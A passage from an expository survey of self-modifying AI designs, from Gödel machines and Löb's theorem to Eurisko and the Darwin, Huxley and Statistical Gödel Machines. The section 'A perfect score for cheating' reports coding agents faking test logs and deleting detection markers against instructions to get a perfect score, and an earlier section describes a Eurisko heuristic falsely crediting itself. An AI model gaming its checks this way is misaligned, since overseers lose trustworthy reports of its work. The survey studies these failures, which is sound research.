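Löb's theorem rules out the general argument for the last two kinds of rewrite, but a special argument might work in a particular environment. One participant in the forum discussion thought it more useful to ask whether a Gödel machine will ever make even one improvement in a complicated environment. The best strategy might be uncomputable, or the machine's axioms might be too weak to prove that the strategy is best. The participant found no convincing answer in Schmidhuber's writings and regarded Löb's theorem as only one of many possible obstacles.

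If this analysis is right, a Gödel machine could still be useful, but it might not be able to improve its own proof searcher, the ability that was supposed to distinguish it from HSEARCH and AIXI*tl*.

### A verifier that never changes

The simpler design from the same forum discussion lacks this feature. A fixed proof searcher, M, improves a separate acting program, O, which at first does nothing. M has a prior and a utility function. Whenever M proves that some program O′ has higher expected utility than O, it replaces O with O′. If it proves that O is optimal, it stops.

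The participant who proposed this argued that little would be lost. A machine that could modify its own searcher might need a century to find its first self-modification, and M could use that century to make O self-modifying instead. M would also find many easy improvements to O without running into Löb's theorem.

The last point is right as long as M compares fixed programs. But if O′ will change itself based on its own proofs in M's theory, M has to trust those proofs, and the obstacle returns. Another participant asked whether M would also have to reason about itself, since O might modify M.

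M's rule is greedy too, at least if it evaluates each program as though it would run until the end. Suppose O earns 0.5 per step and 1,000 steps remain. O′ would earn 0.9 per step but would permanently break a second lever. If M kept running O, after 100 steps it would find a program that uses that lever to earn 1 per step. Waiting would therefore yield 50 + 900 = 950, while switching to O′ would yield 900. M switches because 0.9 is more than 0.5. A Gödel machine would have to compare O′ with continuing the search, so its target theorem would be false.

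Weaver suggests a less drastic restriction. The machine cannot rewrite certain parts of its code, and the rest of the code can compute but not act. A searcher that only proposes proofs need not be reliable, because a fixed checker can examine every proof before the machine acts on it. The machine can then change its searcher freely without risking a wrong decision, although a bad searcher may waste time.

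In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection*, Amin (2026) proposes a similar arrangement for programs that modify themselves. A person, a language model or a search procedure proposes a change, together with evidence that it meets a stated policy. A gate admits the change only if the evidence passes a mechanical check. Amin mentions Eurisko as an early program whose self-modifications nobody could govern this way. She thinks such checks are now practical because proof checkers have matured and language models can write the changes and the proofs.

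Her main example is a tower of interpreters. An interpreter is a program that runs other programs, and each one in the tower is data that the level above can change. One change lets programs use a number as a function, so that applying 2 to 3 and 4 gives the product of all three, 24. The proof checker Lean accepts a proof that all older programs still give the same results, for example that 1 plus 2 is still 3. A change that doubles every numerical result fails because no such proof exists.

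Each gate's policy can also change, but only through the gate one level higher, and Lean's small core stays fixed. The core never has to approve its own replacement, so Löb's theorem does not prevent these changes. But the policy in this example requires only that a change preserve old behavior, not that it be useful, and the proofs do not cover a physical environment.

Checking a proof takes far less time than finding it, so a machine with a permanent checker and a replaceable searcher loses little speed. Permanent axioms are more limiting, because the machine can never use a truth that cannot be proved from them and can never correct a false axiom. If the searcher is permanent too, as in the forum design, the machine also keeps the enormous constant factors that Schmidhuber wanted to remove.

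### Weaker kinds of trust

Some researchers have kept self-approval but replaced "true" with a weaker notion. Weaver uses "assertible", meaning that a statement has a perfect rational justification. In his system, a statement implies its own assertibility, but the reverse does not hold in general. The system can therefore prove that all its theorems are assertible without proving that they are true, and Löb's theorem does not apply. A machine may then act when it has proved that the required statement is assertible, which resolves the cases of the assistant and the robot's arm.

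This trust depends on the original axioms. Weaver proves that if they are sound, the system never shows a false statement of arithmetic to be assertible. If they are merely consistent, it may do so. His example adds to ordinary arithmetic the false axiom that arithmetic is inconsistent, and the resulting system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

Weaver lets an agent hand over all future decisions by making each agent's standard slightly weaker than its successor's. The first agent acts if it can prove that success is "assertibly assertibly … assertible", with the word repeated κ₁ times. The second agent needs κ₂ repetitions and the third κ₃, with each number one less than the last. An ordinary number of repetitions can't keep falling forever, but the theory doesn't specify the values, so no agent can prove that the chain is about to end. All the agents use the same formal system. Weaver suggests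 thinking of κ₁ as a very large unspecified number, and doubts that any solution without such a trick exists.

Another approach replaces proof with probability. Paul Christiano proposed a system that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities. According to *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, if the system gives a statement a probability between *a* and *b*, it is certain that this probability lies between *a* and *b*, but it can never be certain of the exact value. For example, a definite answer to the statement "you give this statement a probability below 30%" would refute itself, so the system gives it a probability of 30% and remains unsure whether the true figure is slightly above or below. A reflective oracle avoids contradiction similarly, by answering at random when a probability exactly equals the threshold it is asked about.

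The proof that such a system exists does not provide a way to compute it, and according to the announcement, the result does not yet remove the Löbian obstacle. One commenter described a choice between a sure 5 and a gamble that pays 10 with 90% probability. An agent whose beliefs satisfy Christiano's principle can still take the 5, because it is certain that it will not gamble and the principle does not restrict its beliefs about what would happen if it did. Fallenstein and Soares report that the procrastination paradox reappears in Christiano's system in almost the same form.

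Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI introduced in 2016, provides an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them as it finds proofs. In the long run, it comes to trust its own later probabilities. But its guarantees hold in the limit, so a robot can't use them to determine how far to trust a particular successor today.

Ahrenbach studies the obstacle in theories of knowledge and belief. The standard logics assume that an agent that knows something also knows that it knows it. With self-referential sentences, this assumption makes Löb's theorem apply to knowledge. If everything known must also be true, the agent knows every statement, including false ones. Ahrenbach proposes two logics without this assumption. In both, an agent believes a statement only if, as far as it can tell, it might know that statement.

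This remedy does not suit a Gödel machine, which can always check a proof it has found and thereby prove that the proof exists. It also seems incomplete, because a version of the knower paradox arises without the assumption that Ahrenbach removes. The paradox concerns the sentence "the agent does not know this sentence". If the agent knew it, the sentence would have to be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know it, which is what the sentence states. This proves the sentence, and both of his logics contain the rule that an agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent also knows it, which is a contradiction.

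### Improvements that no proof will find

A machine that overcame the Löbian obstacle would still miss improvements. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no automatic gate that must always reach a decision about a proposed update can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. For any such gate, there is a program that runs the gate on its own code, fails its task if the gate accepts it and completes the task if the gate rejects it, so either decision is wrong. The result also holds for gates that use randomness, if they must be right at least two thirds of the time.

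They describe the Gödel machine as the standard example of a gate that avoids bad updates by requiring proof, but such a gate misses infinitely many real improvements. In their simplest case, a program succeeds if it eventually prints 1. To approve a new program as better than an old one, the gate needs a proof that the old one never succeeds, and sometimes this is true only because the old program runs forever. A computer could list every improvement that has a proof but not every real improvement, so some real improvements have no proof.

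This limit is broader than Löb's theorem and less informative about any particular machine. It applies even to simple programs that never reason about proofs, but it does not show that anybody would want the missed improvements. Löb's theorem concerns a successor that reasons better by the same standards, which designers clearly do want. Moser and colleagues also note that their theorems do not restrict a gate that consults a person.

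Zhang and colleagues relate the Gödel machine's guarantee to language models. Their idealized self-simulating program makes the same rewrites as a Gödel machine once it adopts Schmidhuber's proof requirement and search method. They therefore conclude that each of these rewrites is globally optimal if the axioms are consistent.

The proof transfers both the guarantee and its limitations. It assumes consistency, as the original argument does, although that argument generally needs soundness. It also covers only the rewrites that the program makes, so it does not show that the program can ever prove that a better searcher is worthwhile. The version with the guarantee has to prove the same target theorem as a Gödel machine, so it faces the same obstacle. Zhang and colleagues write that their program avoids self-referential paradoxes because it relies on a limited model of itself and does not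 try to prove itself correct, but this is true only of the simulation.

The guarantee does not extend to existing language models either. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that any current model has the complete access to its own workings that their program requires. They call what these models can do "quasi-introspection", and say the likely reasons for this limit include incomplete self-access and limited depth of computation.

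## Self-modification judged by tests instead of proofs

A program can also judge a rewrite by running it and measuring the result. This avoids the Löbian obstacle, because nobody has to prove that the successor will reason well. But a test covers only the situations it includes, and a program that tries enough changes will eventually pass by luck or by cheating.

### Eurisko

Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, the program Yudkowsky contrasted with a "clean Cartesian AI", grew out of the failure of an earlier program, AM. AM explored mathematics by making small changes to Lisp code that defined mathematical concepts. It stalled because it could not find new heuristics, or rules of thumb, for the fields it had opened up. Lenat (1983) explains in *EURISKO* that the obvious remedy was to let the program explore heuristics as one more field. At first this didn't work, because although a small change to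 Lisp code often turned one mathematical concept into another, it almost always made a good heuristic useless.

Lenat therefore designed a language in which a heuristic is a record with dozens of slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. Changing one slot usually produces a meaningful new heuristic. Ordinary concepts are stored in the same kind of record, so a heuristic that edits concepts can also edit heuristics. Each record has a Worth between 0 and 1,000, which the program adjusts according to results.

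In 1981 Lenat entered Eurisko in a national tournament of Traveller, a war game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat added 146 concepts by hand, and the program tested fleets in simulated battles. Energy guns, for example, started with a Worth of 500, which fell to 100 after the simulations showed that a ship could carry enough armor to withstand them completely. Eurisko's fleet won the tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organizers then changed the rules, and a different Eurisko fleet won in 1982. Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report in *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures* that the program also produced some novel designs for three-dimensional electronic devices.

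Eurisko did this with Lenat's help. After every 12 hours or so of running time, he checked its work, removed heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he liked. He credited the Traveller victory about 60% to himself and 40% to the program. Schmidhuber criticized Eurisko in 1987 for depending on its user to evaluate results and having no independent way to work out which changes deserved credit. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey he co-wrote, repeats this criticism.

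The credit system was also open to abuse. According to Alex_Altair and Dixon-Luinenburg's encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, one heuristic inserted its own name as the creator of other, useful heuristics, which made the program use it more often. Eurisko also stored its control loop as records so that it could rewrite the loop, but Lenat reports that these rewrites "always resulted in bugs".

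### Undoing changes that did not pay

Schmidhuber's success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, replaces the human judge with a rule about reward. A program changes its own policy, including the part that makes later changes, and saves whatever each change overwrites. At certain times, the algorithm checks whether reward has come in faster since each surviving change than since the one before it. If not, it undoes changes, most recent first, until the condition holds. Ren and colleagues describe this as using backtracking to enforce long-term reward acceleration.

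Let R(t) be the total reward up to step *t*, and let v₁, v₂ and so on be the times of the surviving changes. The condition is

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(v₁))/(t − v₁) < (R(t) − R(v₂))/(t − v₂) < …

Suppose a robot makes change A at step 1,000, when its total reward is 100, and change B at step 2,000, when the total is 300. At step 3,000 the total is 450. The robot has averaged 0.15 per step over its lifetime, 0.175 since A and 0.15 since B. The rate since B is lower than the rate since A, so the algorithm undoes B. It keeps A, at least until the next check, because the rate since A is higher than the lifetime rate.

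The rates include all the time that passes, so a program that spends too long modifying and testing itself lowers its own rate. The algorithm works within a single life, without resetting the world to compare two versions, so it compares different periods. If rewards had become easier for the robot to get after step 2,000, the algorithm might have kept B even if B didn't help. Undoing a change restores the code but doesn't repair an arm that broke in the meantime.

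Yudkowsky's worry that ad hoc self-modification leaves no property to rely on applies well to Eurisko, because its heuristics, their credit and its control loop could all change, and only Lenat's supervision kept them in order. The worry applies less well to the success-story algorithm, whose condition on reward holds after every check, however the program has changed, as long as the program cannot rewrite the check. But this condition concerns only past reward, so it gives little assurance about what the program will do next.

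### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, keep Schmidhuber's idea of a program that rewrites its own code, but judge rewrites by a score on programming tasks instead of a proof of the target theorem. They argue that proving most changes to an AI system beneficial is impossible in practice. For instance, a new tool may improve one language model's performance and worsen another's.

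Their program is a coding agent, which consists of Python code built around a foundation model, a large model that a company has already trained. The code contains the prompts, the tools and the order in which the agent works. The agent can rewrite all of this, but the foundation model stays frozen. The system starts with one simple agent, which can run commands and edit files, and repeats four steps:

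1. Choose a parent from the archive of earlier agents. A high score raises an agent's chance, and having many working children lowers it, but every agent keeps some chance.
2. Let the parent read the logs of its own test runs and propose a new feature.
3. Let the parent add this feature to its own code, which produces a child.
4. Test the child, and add it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

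The archive keeps the search from getting stuck. In the main experiment, two ancestors of the final agent scored lower than their parents, at rounds 4 and 56, but later descendants outperformed all earlier agents. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), a greedy version of the search reached 39.7%, compared with 50.0% for the full system.

The agents were scored on a subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from Python projects that an agent has to fix. The score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model. The agents discovered how to edit individual passages instead of whole files, and to make several attempts at a problem and have a model choose the best.

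Results on a second benchmark, Polyglot, show how much of such a gain may be luck. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The starting agent did about equally well on both sets, so nearly a third of the apparent gain disappeared when Zhang and colleagues added tasks that had not helped to select the winner. The rest of the gain seems to be real. The best agent from the SWE-bench run also doubled the starting agent's score on Polyglot, to 28.9%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, that agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent using the same model.

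### A perfect score for cheating

The agents sometimes gamed their tests. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a summary by the company that employs some of the researchers, describes an agent that wrote a fake log of tests it had never run. The log became part of the agent's input, and the agent later concluded from it that its code had passed.

The researchers then tried to make the system correct this behavior itself. They inserted hidden markers whenever an agent really used a tool, so a marker in the model's ordinary text showed that the model was imitating a tool's output. An agent could earn up to 1 point per task for avoiding such imitations and up to 1 more for using tools in every call to the model. After 150 rounds, one agent had reduced the problem and scored 1.67. Another scored the maximum of 2.0 by removing the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone.

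A search that selects by score alone would prefer the second agent. The researchers noticed the trick because the archive preserves every change to the code. They had also hidden the functions that check for markers, and they report that agents cheated more often when they could see these functions. The agent's solution resembles Ring and Orseau's delusion box, since it alters the signal instead of what the signal is meant to measure. Selection by score was enough to produce this behavior, even though the agent's code contained no goal of maximizing reward.

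### The Huxley-Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on the assumption that an agent that scores well on coding tasks is also good at improving itself. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026), which Schmidhuber co-wrote, reports that this assumption often fails. A mediocre agent may have better descendants than a high-scoring one.

They therefore judge an agent by its clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants. The clade-metaproductivity of an agent is the expected performance of the best agent in its clade when the search ends. Nobody can know this in advance, so the system estimates it by the share of tests that the clade has passed so far:

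estimate = tests passed by the clade / all tests taken by the clade

Suppose agent A has passed 12 of 20 tests and its two children have passed 5 and 4 of 20. Agent B has passed only 8 of 20, but its two children have passed 12 and 13. The Darwin Gödel Machine would favor A as the next parent because A's own score is higher, at 60% to B's 40%. The Huxley-Gödel Machine compares clades, each consisting of an agent and its descendants, so it would favor B, whose clade has passed 33 of 60 tests (55%) to A's 21 (35%). The Huxley-Gödel Machine chooses by Thompson sampling, so A could still be chosen. It also decides after every test whether to test an existing agent again or create a new one, so an agent that fails its first tests doesn't use up much of the budget.

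This estimate had a correlation of 0.78 with actual long-term improvement on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. The measures used by earlier systems had correlations of at most 0.44. The final agent solved 56.7% of a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, which used 2.38 times as much computing time. The difference is only two tasks, so the reduction in computing time is the more convincing result.

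Wang and colleagues also prove that a system with the exact clade-metaproductivity could imitate a Gödel machine, under four conditions:

- Only the final agent's performance counts, and there is no reward along the way.
- Tests are repeatable, so an agent's expected result on a task doesn't depend on when it takes the test or what happened earlier.
- Searching for proofs costs nothing.
- Every self-modification costs exactly one unit of the budget.

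Under these conditions, a Gödel machine only has to decide whether a new child or its parent has better prospects for the rest of the search, which is what clade-metaproductivity measures. But the conditions remove much of what distinguished Schmidhuber's design. His machine has one life, earns reward while it searches and has to account for the time that proofs take. The real system also only estimates clade-metaproductivity, using a clade's average result rather than its best member's. It partly corrects for this by testing stronger agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average.

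### Results in late 2026

*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) changes how agents learn from their archive. Earlier systems usually base a change on one failed attempt. The new system can also compare an agent's attempts at several tasks, or show the agent how one from another lineage handled the same task. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) cites the new system's scores as 78.3% on the 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified and 93.3% on Polyglot.

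These scores are far above the earlier ones, but the system uses a newer foundation model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so they don't show how much the new method adds. Darzi and colleagues make a fairer comparison between the Huxley selection rule and their own method, which predicts how good a change will be before running it. Both methods used the same models and the same number of tests, and the final scores come from tasks not used in the search. The table gives averages over 12 runs.

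| Model and benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley selection | Prediction before running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |

Self-modification added about 4 to 8 percentage points. On Polyglot, replacing GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 added 35 points before the agent had changed any of its code. The language model, which the agent could not rewrite, therefore mattered much more on that benchmark than self-modification. On HumanEval+, the same replacement added only about 1 point, less than self-modification did.

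The tests have also begun to change. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) describes the Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which a reviewer agent assesses each solution before the full test and evolves together with the coding agent.

### An error budget

None of these systems limits the chance of accepting a change that only seems to help. If a program tests 20 useless changes and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) controls this risk over the program's whole history.

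The system can get its proposals from anywhere. Once it has chosen a candidate, it freezes the candidate's code and compares it with the current version on freshly drawn test cases. For the *k*-th comparison, it sets a limit αₖ on the chance of accepting a candidate that is no better than the current version. If these limits add up to at most δ, the probability of ever accepting such a candidate is also at most δ, however many comparisons there are. This bound comes from adding up the chances of error, so the comparisons don't have to be independent.

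One suitable choice is αₖ = δ/(k(k + 1)). With δ = 5%, the budget is:

| Comparison | Limit for this comparison | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0.83% | 3.33% |
| 3 | 0.42% | 3.75% |
| 9 | 0.056% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 4.95% |

The total never reaches 5%. Failed comparisons also use up their share, so a program can't simply try again until it gets lucky.

As the limits shrink, each comparison needs more test cases. Suppose a change raises the average score by 5 percentage points, and the designers want a 90% chance of detecting this. With one standard test that Wu and colleagues discuss, about 9,500 cases are enough for the first comparison and about 20,100 for the hundredth. Other tests may need fewer, but 60 tasks are clearly too few to establish such an improvement with this method.

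In one of their experiments, a program adjusted a method of numerical integration over 40 rounds. When it accepted every change that looked good on eight test cases, it accepted at least one change that brought no improvement in 76.5% of 2,000 runs. Both this figure and the guarantee cover changes that had no effect as well as harmful ones.

The guarantee is narrower than Schmidhuber's because it compares only average scores on a fixed set of tasks or distribution of cases, whereas his target theorem compares everything that will follow from switching or not switching. A system that rejects every change also satisfies the test-based guarantee. The checker, its data and the record of the error budget must remain outside the program's reach. That would keep an agent from deleting the markers in a test, but if the score rewards the wrong behavior, the system will certify that behavior as an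 improvement.

### When better scores make learning impossible

Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) study a more gradual failure in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*. A learner may accept a series of changes that each improve its results on the available data and still lose the ability to generalize.

Suppose a program learns to sort points on a line into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. It can raise the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its results. With ten data points, a polynomial of degree 9 can reproduce any assignment of classes, including a random one, so a perfect result on those points is no evidence that the program will classify the next one correctly.

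The relevant measure is the VC dimension of a family of rules, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For polynomials of degree *d* on a line, it is *d* + 1. The paper considers all the rules that a program could reach through its own changes. It proves that the program is still guaranteed to learn from enough data, whatever the source, if and only if this family has a bounded capacity, such as a finite VC dimension. As a safeguard, the paper proposes accepting a change only if it improves results on separate validation data by a set margin and keeps capacity below a limit that depends on the amount of data.

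The theorem assumes independent examples from a fixed source. A robot whose actions influence what it sees violates this assumption. The paper's decision rule also requires only a proof of an immediate gain in utility. A Gödel machine has to consider the rest of its lifetime, so it could reject a higher degree if its axioms let it prove that the change would harm later learning. The theorem's guarantee must also hold for every possible source of data, and a program that loses this guarantee may still do well on the data it receives.

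### What rewriting cannot add

Computability also limits self-improvement, however much data the program has. *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (Lu, 2026) proves that a program that revises itself by computable steps can solve only problems that were already computable with its original resources, even if it also rewrites the part that makes the revisions. This is because one fixed program could simulate the entire process. A self-improving program on an ordinary computer will therefore never become AIXI or build a reflective oracle.

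Outside help can raise this limit only if it provides answers that the program could not compute with its own resources. A finite file, such as a trained model, does not raise it, because a programmer could have written the file into the original program. But the theorem does not limit how much faster or more useful a program can become, which is what most people mean by self-improvement.

Lu also shows how a program can pass its tests without having learned the right rule. Suppose a teacher's rule adds up some of the last three binary digits of a number and gives 1 if the sum is odd and 0 otherwise. The learner asks about 3, 5 and 6, which end in 011, 101 and 110, and gets the answers 0, 1 and 1. Two rules fit these answers, one using the last two digits and the other using only the third from the end, but they disagree about the number 1. The third answer followed from the first two, so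 the learner gained nothing by asking for it. Asking about 1 instead would have shown which rule was right.

In this example, the learner can tell which questions are enough because it knows what kinds of rules are possible. Lu proves that no general method can find a sufficient set of questions for arbitrary programs, even when there are only two candidates. The two programs might compute the same function, in which case the search for a question that separates them never ends.

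### What stays fixed

The table compares these systems with the original Gödel machine.

| System | Parts no rewrite can change | Self-model | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | The underlying Lisp system | Records of its heuristics and control loop | None |
| Success-story algorithm | The check on reward | None required | After each check, reward has come in faster since each surviving change than since the one before |
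| Darwin and Huxley-Gödel Machines | The foundation model, the tests and the search through the archive | The agent's source code and test logs | None for the real systems |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | The checker, its data and the error budget | None required | With probability at least 1 − δ, every accepted change raises the average score |
| Gödel machine | The hardware rule, the clock and the input | Axioms about the hardware and the initial software | Each rewrite has higher expected utility than carrying on, if the axioms are sound |

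The Darwin and Huxley agents can read their own Python code, but the frozen model does most of their reasoning, and the code doesn't describe how the model works. A Gödel machine's axioms describe all its initial software, so in this respect the newer systems are further from a naturalistic design.

Testing does have one advantage that a naturalistic design could use. A test runs on a physical computer, so it can reveal effects that the designers left out of their axioms. If a rewrite makes a processor overheat and produce errors, the rewrite's test score will fall, even though nobody wrote an axiom about heat. A Gödel machine without such an axiom might prove that the same rewrite is an improvement.

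But this works only for damage that the system can survive and reverse. Zhang and colleagues test every agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm, and Wang, Piękos and colleagues assume that each trial starts afresh. If a robot tests whether an anvil will destroy its only computer, and the anvil does, the robot cannot restore the computer from an archive.
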